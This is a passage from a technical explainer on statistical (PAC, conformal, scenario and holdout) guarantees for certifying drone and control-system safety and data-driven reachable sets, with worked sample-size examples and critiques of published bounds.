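With d = 10, dropping ten samples raises the requirement from 643 to about 1,290. The bound includes the first factor because the engineer can choose which samples to drop after seeing them all. Some removal procedures allow tighter bounds. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses such a procedure by Romao and colleagues, which assumes that at each stage the samples that determine the solution are enough to reproduce it.

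### Counting the samples that mattered

The number of decision variables can be much larger than the number of samples that determine a design. A controller may have 50 adjustable parameters when only three samples constrain their values. In their "wait-and-judge" approach, Campi and Garatti first solve the problem, count the samples that determined the solution, and calculate ε from that count.

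Many learning algorithms, including the training of neural networks, do not rely on an identifiable handful of samples. Pick-to-Learn creates such a handful by running the algorithm inside a loop:

1. Start with any initial design and an empty training list.
2. Among the samples outside the list, find the one that violates the requirement most.
3. Add it to the list and run the learning algorithm on the list alone.
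4. Repeat until the design meets the requirement on every sample outside the list.

If the list ends with k of the N samples, Paccagnan and colleagues bound the violation probability by the value of ε between k/N and 1 that solves

(δ/N) · Σₘ₌ₖᴺ⁻¹ [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1 − ε)^−(N−m) = 1.

As in scenario optimisation, a small group of samples determines the design and the others test it. The factor δ/N appears because the engineer does not know the group's size beforehand and must divide δ among the N possible sizes.

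With 1,000 samples, the bound is 2.5% if the list has three samples, 3.8% if it has ten, and 7.0% if it has 30. For a convex scenario program with ten decision variables, the bound is 3.2%, which is lower than 3.8% because the limit of ten is set in advance.

An engineer could instead train on 700 samples and keep 300 for testing. If none of the 300 fails, the bound is 4.5%. Pick-to-Learn gives a tighter bound only if its list has 13 samples or fewer, but the algorithm can use all 1,000 samples to build the design. Paccagnan and colleagues also allow the engineer to stop the loop early. In that case, k includes any samples outside the list that still fail. The engineer can try every stopping point and keep the best result if they replace δ with δ/N.

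### Conformal prediction and its two kinds of coverage

Split conformal prediction starts with an existing estimate and adjusts its size. For the drone, the engineer might have drawn an ellipse from earlier runs. They then score K new calibration runs by how far outside the ellipse each one ends, with negative scores for runs that end inside. The adjusted set contains all points whose score is at most a threshold q.

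For a target violation probability α, the usual choice of q is the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest calibration score. If the runs are i.i.d., the next score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 possible ranks, ties aside. It therefore exceeds q with probability at most α.

This probability is over both the calibration runs and the next run, so this guarantee, called marginal coverage, is an average over calibration sets. It has one layer of probability, while a PAC guarantee has two. An engineer who calibrates a drone once gets one threshold, and its coverage may be above or below that average.

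The difference can be calculated exactly. Suppose r calibration scores lie above the threshold, with r fixed in advance, and the scores have a continuous distribution. The violation probability V then follows a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and K − r, whatever the distribution of the scores. To see why, replace each score with the probability that a new score would be smaller. This turns the scores into random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and V is the distance from 1 to the (r + 1)th largest of them. It follows that

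Pᴷ[ V ≤ ε ] = 1 − Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(K, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴷ⁻ⁱ.

With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the usual rule leaves four scores above the threshold. The violation probability averages 5% across calibration sets, but it is above 5% for about 44% of them and above 10% for 2.5%.

Training-conditional coverage is a PAC guarantee for the calibration set the engineer actually has. To obtain it, the engineer chooses r so that the sum in the formula is at most δ. With 1,000 calibration runs and a limit of 5%, the usual rule leaves 49 scores above the threshold, while a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶ allows only 20. This makes the set larger but gives a much stronger guarantee from the same runs.

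The gap between the two kinds of coverage narrows as the calibration set grows. For α = 0.05, the standard deviation of V is about 2.2 percentage points with 99 runs and 0.7 with 1,000. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Split-Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new proofs that coverage given the calibration data is close to the target with high probability. The distribution of coverage depends only on the calibration size and the target level, and *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) uses this to derive a rule for choosing the calibration size.

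### The holdout method and a comparison

The holdout method needs a bound for only one learned object, which the engineer fixes before testing it on fresh samples. The engineer counts the failures and then applies the exact binomial bound to that count, without a union bound over the possible counts.

This works because the upper limit rises with the number of failures, so it falls below the true failure rate only when the number of failures is at or below some fixed value. By the definition of the binomial bound, the probability of a count that low is at most δ.

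| Method | What the bound covers | Samples for ε = 0.05, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout, no failures | One fixed object | 270 |
| Conformal prediction, threshold at the largest score | One adjustable threshold | 270 |
| Finite list, no failures | A million candidates | 553 |
| PAC-Bayes, no failures | Distributions with a divergence of 10 from the prior | 589 |
| Convex scenario program, exact bound | Designs that ten samples can determine | 643 |
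| Pick-to-Learn, ten samples in the list | Designs built from a list of unknown length | 766 |
| Convex scenario program, simple bound | Designs that ten samples can determine | 953 |
| VC bound, d = 10 | Every member of the class | 8,205 |

The sample sizes differ mainly because the holdout bound applies to one object fixed beforehand, the scenario bound to a design chosen from the data, and the VC bound to every member of a class. The 270 holdout samples are in addition to the data used to build the object, while the 643 scenario samples are used both to build the design and to certify it, so the sample sizes alone do not rank the methods by efficiency. If building the object takes more than 373 samples, the scenario program needs less data in total.

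The table also uses d for both the VC dimension, in the VC bound, and the number of decision variables, in the scenario bound. The two can be equal, but a program with few variables can still define a class with a high VC dimension. The engineer cannot always replace the VC bound with the scenario bound, because the scenario bound requires solving a convex optimisation problem.

### How conformal, scenario and holdout bounds are related

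Conformal prediction can be written as a scenario program with one decision variable, the threshold q. The program minimizes q while keeping all but r of the scores at or below it. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) and Calafiore both use this formulation. If the engineer fixes r in advance, conformal prediction and the scenario approach select the same threshold and have the same Beta distribution of violation probabilities. Calafiore credits O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos with establishing the connection in both directions.

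Conformal prediction is less directly related to the holdout method, in which the engineer fixes the set and uses the data to determine the level. Conformal prediction does the reverse. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, combined the two. They used a neural network to find states from which three vehicles could avoid collision, then simulated 3,684,118 runs from states that the network classified as safe. Vehicles collided in 731 of the runs. Lin and Bansal used this count to set the conformal level to α = (731 + 1)/(3,684,118 + 1), then applied the conformal theorem.

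In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) point out that choosing the conformal level after counting the failures is an error. The theorem applies to a threshold whose rank is chosen in advance, but here the rank depended on the data.

Lin and Bansal's final formula is nevertheless the exact binomial bound, which is valid for a fixed set by the holdout argument. So their conclusion that about 99.979% of the states are safe, with 90% confidence, holds despite the error in its proof. They also use the formula to choose among many candidate sets, which requires a union bound. But they set δ to 10⁻¹⁶ there, so even a million candidates would raise the total failure probability only to 10⁻¹⁰.

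Dietrich and colleagues repair the conformal argument by applying the union bound to all K + 1 possible failure counts, which replaces δ with δ/(K + 1). The repaired bound is always weaker than the holdout bound. In their tests on a simulated oscillator with δ = 10⁻⁹, the holdout method certified an average violation probability of 2.26% with 1,500 samples, compared with 2.80% for the repaired conformal bound. With 15,000 samples, the figures were 0.73% and 0.84%. However, the repaired bound covers every possible threshold at once, so an engineer can look at the scores before choosing one.

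Dietrich and colleagues also state a formula, their Proposition 1, for the accuracy at which conformal prediction and scenario optimisation with discarded samples yield the same set. For S samples it is

ε = A − √(A² − 1), where A = 1 + S ln(1/δ).

This formula cannot be a valid PAC guarantee. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.01, it gives ε ≈ 0.00011. Even if 1,000 holdout samples produced no failures, they would justify only ε ≈ 0.0046, about 42 times as large. The formula also gives −0.9 as the number of samples to discard, which is impossible.

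The derivation wrongly equates two different rules for discarding samples. The usual conformal rule is designed for average coverage and discards about εS samples, while the scenario rule is designed for high confidence and discards √(2εS ln(1/δ)) fewer. The two numbers agree only if this difference is slightly below one sample, which requires an ε so small that neither rule discards anything. The methods do coincide, as Calafiore describes, when both discard the same fixed number of samples and use the same binomial formula.

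The same difference affects what Dietrich and colleagues conclude about sample sizes. They report that conformal prediction needs more data than scenario optimisation, and in one comparison they calibrate with 72,347 samples because they require coverage to stay between 94.5% and 95.5%. An engineer who only needs the violation probability to stay below 5% can use the same number of samples for both methods. Dietrich and colleagues also recommend the holdout method for certifying an object that already exists, and scenario optimisation for designing and certifying one from the same data. This advice does not depend on the sample-size comparison.

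### The dispute over conformal safety certificates

Coppola and Mazo (2025) go further, arguing in their note *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that conformal prediction is unsuitable for certifying the probability that a system is safe. They describe three papers as incorrect for using it this way, including those by Lin and Bansal and by Vincent and colleagues.

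Their counterexample has two calibration runs, each of which succeeds or fails. The engineer fixes the level so that the method predicts "safe or unsafe" for the next run if both calibration runs failed, and "safe" otherwise. If the target is a violation probability of at most 20%, the theorem guarantees that the prediction meets this target with probability at least 0.2², or 4%.

Now suppose the system fails 30% of the time. The prediction "safe" is then wrong for 30% of new runs, so it always misses the target. The theorem still holds because both calibration runs fail 9% of the time, and the prediction is then "safe or unsafe", which is never wrong. An engineer who sees one success and one failure would misunderstand the guarantee if they took the prediction "safe" as evidence that the failure rate is at most 20%. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the guarantee concerns how often the prediction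 set is large enough and does not estimate the failure rate.

The warning is justified, but the note overstates the difference between the two methods. The engineer can turn the predictions into a valid upper limit on the failure rate by reporting 20% after "safe" and 100% after "safe or unsafe". If the true failure rate is 30%, this limit is correct in 9% of cases, more than the guaranteed 4%. Such low confidence is useless, but with more runs the same construction gives a meaningful test for any fixed number of failures. Finding the lowest valid limit for each number of failures gives the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. In this sense, Vincent and colleagues were right that the conformal result reduces to this bound for pass-or-fail data, though the reduction needs the argument about rising limits given above for the holdout method.

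Neither Lin and Bansal nor Vincent and colleagues appear to have published a reply. Dietrich and colleagues cite the note and likewise favour the holdout method for a set that is already fixed. For that task, the binomial bound is simpler to justify and at least as tight. Conformal prediction is more useful when the engineer can still change the set and wants the data to determine its size.

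## What does "distribution-free" still assume?

A distribution-free bound holds for a distribution of any shape, but it still assumes that the test runs and the deployed system share one distribution and that the runs are independent, or at least exchangeable. It limits only the average risk over that distribution. If the assumptions fail, or if a flight meets a situation much more dangerous than the average, the actual risk can be far above the stated ε.

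### Exchangeable runs

Runs are exchangeable if changing their order does not change their joint probability. I.i.d. runs are exchangeable, but exchangeable runs can depend on each other. If an engineer picks one drone at random from a factory and flies it repeatedly, a failure in one flight makes failures in the others more likely, yet the order of the flights does not matter. Split conformal prediction needs only exchangeability for its average coverage, because its proof only requires that the next score is equally likely to take any rank.

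The next run must also be exchangeable with the test runs. Suppose one drone in ten has a defect that makes every flight fail, and the others never fail. An engineer who flies a single drone 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the exact binomial bound on the failure probability is 0.3%. This bound is valid for the drone they tested, but a customer's drone fails with probability 10%. The 1,000 flights amount to only one sample of the factory's output. To learn about that output, the engineer would have to pick a new drone at random for each flight.

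### A distribution that the engineer chose

In simulation, the engineer usually chooses the sampling distribution. For the drone, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws all six starting values and both inputs uniformly from their allowed ranges. ε is therefore a share of these draws, which may differ greatly from the corresponding share of real flights.

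Suppose the estimated set misses exactly the runs where altitude, vertical speed and thrust all start in the lowest tenth of their ranges. Under uniform sampling, such a run has probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. If real flights tend to be low, descending and short of power, each variable might start in its lowest tenth half the time. If the three also vary independently, the probability rises to 0.5³, or 12.5%.

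The engineer can allow for this if they know how far the two distributions differ. If no situation is more than c times as likely in operation as in the simulation, the real violation probability is at most cε. In the example, c is 5³ = 125. If all eight variables were concentrated in the same way, c would be about 390,000.

The reachable set is the same for every sampling distribution that covers all the allowed starting states and disturbances, but some distributions need far fewer samples than others to approximate it. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara et al., 2026) studies how many samples it takes to come within a given distance of every reachable state. Its guarantee assumes that the sampling density is at least a fraction ρ of the uniform density throughout the initial set, and requires a number of samples proportional to 1/ρ. If the engineer samples one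 corner of that set a hundred times less densely than uniform sampling would, the guarantee requires a hundred times as many samples.

### Losses with a known limit

The binomial bound works for any distribution partly because each run counts as either 0 or 1. An average can't be bounded this way if the quantity has no upper limit. Suppose the engineer wants an upper limit on the average repair cost per flight, and 1,000 test flights have needed no repairs. Any procedure must give some limit, say $10. But the drone might cause $20 million of damage in one flight in a million. Its average cost is then $20 per flight, yet 99.9% of such test series would contain no damage and lead to the incorrect $10 limit. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the rare accident could be even more expensive.

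Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that this difficulty is general. A tiny change to any distribution can move its mean by any amount while leaving most samples unaffected. It follows, as Romano and Wolf (2000) state in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, that no bounded confidence interval for the mean can have guaranteed coverage without some restriction on the distribution.

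A known maximum loss makes it possible to bound the average loss. If damage cannot exceed $10,000 per flight, then after 1,000 flights Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true average is at most $387 above the observed one. With a maximum of $20 million, the margin is about $774,000.

The engineer can also bound the chance that a new flight has a higher cost than any of 1,000 test flights. With 95% confidence, that chance is at most 0.3%. This holds for any cost distribution, but it doesn't limit how high the cost of such a flight would be.

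The average can have an asymptotic guarantee even though a distribution-free PAC guarantee for it is impossible. The coverage of the usual interval based on the central limit theorem approaches 95% as the sample grows, for every distribution with finite variance. This includes the costs of the drone with the $20 million accidents, but 1,000 flights are far too few for the coverage to be close to 95%, and this can't be detected from the data.

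### An average over situations

Suppose 5% of flights take place in storms. A prediction set can miss the true outcome on every one of those flights and still cover 95% of flights overall. But the engineer usually knows the weather before take-off and needs the risk for that particular flight.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes marginal coverage, which averages over all situations, from conditional coverage, which must hold in each one. It restates an earlier proof that conditional coverage is impossible in any useful form without further assumptions. If situations vary continuously, a method that guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length in almost every situation. No two flights start in exactly the same conditions, so data from past flights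 can never rule out that the drone will behave differently on the next one.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of flights. Marginal coverage of 99.5% is enough to meet it, because a set that missed more than 5% of flights in such a group would miss more than 0.5% of all flights. For normally distributed errors, the 99.5% interval is about 43% wider than the 95% interval. They proved that no method can do meaningfully better if the guarantee has to cover every possible group of at least that size.

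The engineer can do better by naming a few groups in advance, such as calm, windy and stormy flights, and calibrating each separately. With the usual conformal rule, each group needs at least 19 calibration runs for 95% coverage. If the engineer wants coverage for more groups, but not all possible groups, the difficulty depends on the VC dimension of the collection. When this dimension is small compared with the number of samples, the method of Barber and colleagues gives intervals close to the best of their kind.

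The confidence level 1 − δ protects against an unlucky calibration set but doesn't address this problem. As *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) points out, such guarantees still average over the test points. Some methods achieve conditional coverage by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly from one situation to the next, but only in the limit of infinite data.

### Finite-sample bounds that need a smoothness limit

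Many learning-based controllers use Gaussian-process regression, which estimates an unknown function f from noisy measurements. After N measurements, it gives a prediction μ_N(x) and a standard deviation σ_N(x) for every input x. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ_N(x)| ≤ κ_N σ_N(x) for all x and all N, where

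κ_N = B + R √( ln det(K_N + λI) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

K_N is a matrix of the similarities between measured inputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance used in the regression. The engineer supplies the other two constants, R and B. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. B is an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a measure of size that is large for functions that vary quickly.

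This bound holds at every sample size, but it is not distribution-free because it depends on B and R. Unlike the i.i.d. bounds, however, it allows the engineer to choose each measurement based on earlier ones.

Engineers have often replaced κ_N with a guess. The best-studied case is SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller on the real machine and is supposed to try only settings that are safe with high probability. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), by Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, reports that every known implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a guess, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. The older theoretical values were so large that the algorithm could hardly explore.

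To test the guess of 2, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets from each. On average, the bound failed somewhere for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the guess must have failed very often for some functions and rarely for others. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function:

| Scaling factor κ | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
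|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula with the true norm, δ = 0.01 | 0 |
| Valid formula with a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |

At δ = 0.01, about 100 unsafe runs would have been acceptable. The experiment covers only one function, but it shows that a valid formula offers little protection if the engineer enters the wrong norm.

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to bound the norm from what they know about a machine. They propose a version of SafeOpt whose safety relies on a bound on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function can change. Engineers can sometimes obtain a Lipschitz constant from physics or detailed simulations.

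*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data, deliberately erring high, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. Any such estimate needs its own assumption, because the function could have a narrow spike between the measured points. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), which develops a faster approximation for model predictive control, still requires a bound on the norm and a noise parameter.

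### One long trajectory

Measurements from one long flight are not independent. A drone that is too high now will probably still be too high a moment later. In the scalar system xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + wₜ with a = 0.9, deviations k steps apart have correlation 0.9ᵏ. Averaging n steps estimates the mean deviation about as precisely as averaging n(1 − a)/(1 + a) independent measurements, so 1,000 steps have an effective sample size of about 53.

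A rigorous bound requires a stronger assumption called mixing, which means the future becomes nearly independent of the past as the gap between them grows. The mixing coefficient b(k) measures the dependence that remains after k steps. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the engineer keeps only every kth measurement, they can treat the remaining m measurements as independent by adding about m·b(k) to the failure probability δ.

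Suppose the engineer wants to show that the deviation exceeds a safe limit at most 0.1% of the time. With δ = 0.05, this takes 2,996 independent measurements without a violation. Once the scalar system has settled, b(k) is about 0.32 × 0.9ᵏ for large k. To add no more than 0.01 to δ, the engineer must keep only every 109th step, so the flight has to last about 327,000 steps.

This calculation also requires an upper bound on b(k), which the engineer cannot get from the recording alone because the drone might have a second mode that it enters once in a million steps. A bound for a single trajectory can hold at a finite sample size, but it needs an assumption about how quickly the influence of the system's past fades, or about the system's structure, as in the result of Tsiamis and colleagues for linear systems.

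Restarting the system for each trajectory avoids the problem of dependent samples. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh count each whole trajectory as one sample. Steps within a trajectory can depend on each other in any way, as long as the engineer draws each trajectory independently. However, a trajectory of 1,000 steps adds only one to the sample size.

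### When deployment differs from testing

Suppose the deployed distribution differs from the tested one by τ in total variation. No event is then more than τ more likely in deployment than in testing, so a violation probability of at most ε in testing becomes at most

ε + τ

in deployment. With ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 0.011, eleven times the tested figure. More testing lowers ε but leaves τ unchanged, so even unlimited simulation could not support a failure rate below 1%.

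The worst case is a simulator that omits a cause of real failures. If birds bring down 1% of real flights and the simulator has no birds, the simulated failure rate is too low by about one percentage point. The factor c from the earlier example cannot describe this error, because bird strikes have probability zero in the simulation.

Robust conformal methods enlarge the prediction set to stay valid for every distribution within a chosen distance τ of the calibration distribution. Hashemi and colleagues use such a method to account for the gap between a simulator and the real system. When the distance is total variation, this roughly means subtracting τ from the allowed violation probability. An engineer with 1,000 simulated calibration runs and τ = 0.01 would aim for 96.1% coverage in the simulator to cover 95% of real trajectories. If τ is at least as large as the allowed violation probability,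 the method gives no usable set.

The engineer still has to find τ, which Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge is usually unknown. In their experiments, which included a quadcopter with 12 state variables, the "real" system was a second simulation with altered parameters. They used 300,000 trajectories to estimate the shift in the prediction errors and check that it stayed within the assumed limit. An engineer with that many real flights could calibrate on them directly and would not need τ. The method is more useful when other knowledge of the simulator's errors provides a limit on τ, but the guarantee then depends on that knowledge.

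Another approach gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble deployment. This requires the ratio of the deployment and calibration probability densities. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such quantities are hard to evaluate, especially with many variables, and that this has limited practical use. For a self-driving car, the ratio would have to reflect changes in traffic density, road visibility and social norms, which *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists as possible causes of a shift.

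### Adaptive methods and long-run averages

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no limit on the shift. After each prediction, the algorithm checks whether the outcome fell inside the predicted set. It makes the next set larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success, by changing the level αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a small step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Summing these changes over T predictions shows that the average miss rate differs from α by the total change in the level divided by γT. The level stays within or close to the range from 0 to 1, because the set contains everything when the level is below 0 and nothing when it is above 1. The average miss rate is therefore within about 1/(γT) of the target for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary.

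With γ = 0.01, the difference is at most about 10 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.1 points after 100,000. This bounds the average at each sample size, but not the probability of a miss at any particular step. With a target of 5%, 1,900 successes in calm weather can raise the level from 0.05 to 1, and the algorithm can then miss 100 times in a row when a storm begins. The miss rate over these 2,000 predictions is still exactly 5%. In this respect, the guarantee is closer to an asymptotic one than to a PAC bound. The algorithm also adjusts after each miss, which assumes that the drone survives it.

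More flexible versions have the same limitation. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that AdaptNC, which adjusts the scores as well as the threshold, also guarantees coverage on average over the long run.

### When the controller causes the shift

A new controller changes which states the system visits and how others react to it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift. It can occur even if the weather, the machine and the traffic rules stay the same. The problem is circular, because the engineer uses the measured errors to set the controller's safety margin, and the new margin changes the errors.

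*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must not fall below zero. According to the engineer's model, an input u changes x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, which is in the opposite direction.

Suppose the calibration runs start between 0 and 1, last one unit of time and use the constant input −1. In reality x rises, so every run is safe. The model's error, the gap between the true and predicted rates, stays below about 6.3 in 95% of runs.

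The engineer now builds a controller that should tolerate errors of up to 6.3. With its remaining constant set to 1, it must choose an input of at least 6.3 − x. If the model were right to within 6.3, this input would keep x above zero. In the true system the input pushes x down, and every run leaves the safe set within 0.12 units of time. The calibration covered only errors at an input of −1, and the larger inputs have raised the model's error to at least 12.6. Few engineers would use a model that is wrong about which way the input moves x, but the conformal theorem does not exclude such a model.

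One solution is to change the controller in small steps. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collect new data under the current controller before each update. They then widen the measured margin by the largest increase in error the update could cause. Calculating this increase requires Lipschitz constants that limit how strongly the vehicle responds to its inputs and how strongly the people around it respond to the vehicle. They also assume that the first controller is safe. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds after every update, with both ε and δ.

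*Who Moved My Distribution?* looks for a margin at which the distribution stops shifting, and aims to make the controller that uses that margin safe. This doesn't by itself protect the system during the updates needed to reach that margin.

The engineer can avoid the sensitivity limits by freezing the finished controller and testing it on fresh runs, which makes the holdout bound valid again. But if a simulator isn't accurate enough, these runs must use the real machine with an uncertified controller. Any later change to the controller requires new tests or an argument that the change's effect is bounded.

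## How are PAC bounds used in reachability analysis?

In reachability analysis, engineers use PAC bounds to certify that a set fitted to simulated end points will also contain almost all future ones. The first such bounds for flexible, curved sets fixed the number of simulation runs in advance and required far more runs than turned out to be necessary. Testing a finished set on new runs usually gives a stronger guarantee from less data, and it also works for sets produced by a neural network.

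### Reachable sets as supports

Estimating a reachable set from simulations can be treated as estimating the support of a random variable from samples, a problem statisticians have studied since the early 1960s. The support is the smallest closed set that contains the variable's value with probability 1. An engineer can draw the starting state and the disturbance from distributions that cover every allowed value, which makes the end point of a run a random variable. If the end point depends continuously on the starting state and disturbance, its support is the reachable set, including the boundary.

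A PAC guarantee limits the violation probability of the estimate but not its volume. The whole state space would have a violation probability of zero, so Devonport and colleagues also look for a set with a small volume.

### The Christoffel function

Their estimates use the Christoffel function, a tool from approximation theory. For a distribution of end points and a degree k, the function's value Λ(x) is the smallest average of P² over the end points among all polynomials P of degree at most k with P(x) = 1. If x is far from all the end points, some polynomial can equal 1 at x and stay close to 0 at the end points, so Λ(x) is small. Λ(x) is larger when x is among the end points, because no polynomial of low degree can do this there.

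The engineer can calculate Λ(x) without searching through polynomials. Let z(x) be the list of all monomials of degree at most k. For two state variables and k = 2, these are 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². If M is the average of the matrix z·zᵀ over the end points, then

1/Λ(x) = z(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ z(x).

This inverse is large outside the support, so the estimate consists of all points where it stays below a threshold. For k = 1 it is 1 plus the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and the estimate is an ellipse. Higher degrees allow curved sets, sets with holes and sets in several pieces. They also separate the inside from the outside more sharply, as the values of 1/Λ(x) for a uniform distribution between −1 and 1 illustrate:

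| Degree k | Centre, x = 0 | Edge, x = 1 | Outside, x = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 121 | 336,000 |

The algorithm that Devonport and colleagues propose has five steps:

1. Choose ε, δ and k, and calculate the number of runs N from the VC bound.
2. Simulate N runs from random starting states and disturbances.
3. Average z·zᵀ over the N end points to estimate M, and invert the result.
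4. Calculate zᵀM⁻¹z at every end point and let α be the largest value.
5. Return the set of all points where zᵀM⁻¹z is at most α.

The set contains all N end points by construction. Its boundary is where a polynomial of degree 2k equals zero, so its VC dimension is at most the number of coefficients in such a polynomial. With two state variables, that number is 6 for k = 1, where the set is an ellipse, and 231 for k = 10. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the VC bound requires 6,222 runs for k = 1 and 156,626 for k = 10.

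### What the limit theorems cover

*The empirical Christoffel function with applications in Machine Learning* (Lasserre and Pauwels, 2017) proves two kinds of limit theorem about these sets. In the first, the true distribution is known and the degree grows. If the density stays above a positive constant on the support, then for suitable thresholds the sets converge to the support in Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point of either set to the other set. In the second, the degree is fixed, and the function estimated from samples converges to the true Christoffel function of that degree as the number of samples grows.

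The engineer needs to combine the two, because they have only samples and want a high degree. With k fixed at 1, more data only make the ellipse more precise, even if the reachable set is a ring. If the degree is too high for the number of samples, the estimate bends around individual points. Lasserre and Pauwels saw signs of this when they tried to recover a star-shaped region, and they left the choice of degree for a given sample size to future research.

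*Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function* (Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels, 2019) gives a rule for choosing the polynomial degree. If the density stays above a positive constant on its support, the degree should grow in proportion to n^(1/(p+2)), where n is the number of samples and p is the number of state variables. With high probability, the Hausdorff distance between the estimate and the support then shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/(p+2)). Halving the error takes about 16 times as many samples with two state variables and 256 times as many with six.

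This result gives an error at a stated sample size, but it is not distribution-free. The boundary must be smooth enough for a ball of some fixed radius to roll along both sides, which rules out corners. The engineer must also know that radius and how the density behaves near the boundary, and Vu and colleagues acknowledge that these are typically unknown. Even when they are known, the theorem applies only to enormous samples. For points spread uniformly over a disc of radius 1, its formulas require more than 10³⁶ samples at 95% confidence. In their planar experiments, Vu and colleagues used simpler choices, including the same threshold as in step 4 above, and recovered one shape with a hole and another in four pieces.

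The PAC theorem of Devonport and colleagues holds for any polynomial degree and any distribution once the number of samples N reaches the stated size. Even if a poorly chosen degree produces a loose ellipse around a ring-shaped reachable set, the ellipse still contains nearly all future end points. However, the theorem bounds only the probability that a future end point falls outside the estimated set, not the distance between the estimated and true reachable sets.

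### The oscillator experiment

Devonport and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Duffing oscillator, a standard two-variable model of chaotic motion. The runs started in a square 0.1 units wide and lasted 100 units of time, and their end points formed a curved cloud with an empty region inside. With k = 10, the 156,626 runs and the fitting took 39 minutes on a laptop and 41 seconds on a 96-core cloud machine. The estimated set followed the cloud's curved outline and left out the empty region.

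They then simulated 46,052 fresh runs, of which one (about 2 in 100,000) ended outside the set. They concluded with 99.99% confidence that the violation probability is at most about 1%. The exact binomial bound, applied to the same data, lowers this limit to about 0.05% with δ = 10⁻⁹. The VC bound had guaranteed 5% with that same δ, a limit a hundred times higher.

The VC bound is loose here because it must also hold for a set whose 231 coefficients are tuned so that its boundary passes just outside each sample. But the algorithm obtains the shape by averaging over all the runs, each of which contributes only 1/156,626 of the average. Only the threshold α depends on an extreme sample. If the shape were fixed, a new run would have a 1 in 156,627 chance of exceeding the largest earlier value, and the engineer would expect 0.3 misses among the 46,052 fresh runs. The one observed miss is consistent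 with this.

An engineer can turn this reasoning into a guarantee by fitting the shape on one set of runs and choosing the threshold on another. The second set needs only 405 runs for ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹. Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023) do this with the Christoffel function and conformal prediction in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*. They also describe transductive conformal prediction, which needs no separate calibration set. To decide whether a point belongs in the estimate, the algorithm adds it to the data, refits the function and checks how the point ranks among the others. Refitting for every point would normally be slow, so they update the function incrementally. In general, this kind of conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage.

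Calibration can also make a set less safe. When Dietrich and colleagues applied the usual conformal rule to an ellipse for the oscillator, with a 5% target and 1,047 runs, its area fell by 3.2 from about 19.5. The original ellipse already contained more than 95% of end points, and the rule removed the excess. A scenario program with the same ε and δ = 10⁻⁹ reduced the area by only 0.2.

### How much PAC-Bayes saves

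Devonport and colleagues compared the VC and PAC-Bayes bounds on three systems, using ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹. The PAC-Bayes algorithm divides δ among its batches of runs, so the engineer can stop after any batch and still have a valid bound.

| System | VC bound, polynomial | PAC-Bayes, polynomial | PAC-Bayes, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 70,307 runs | 11,000 runs | 30,000 runs |
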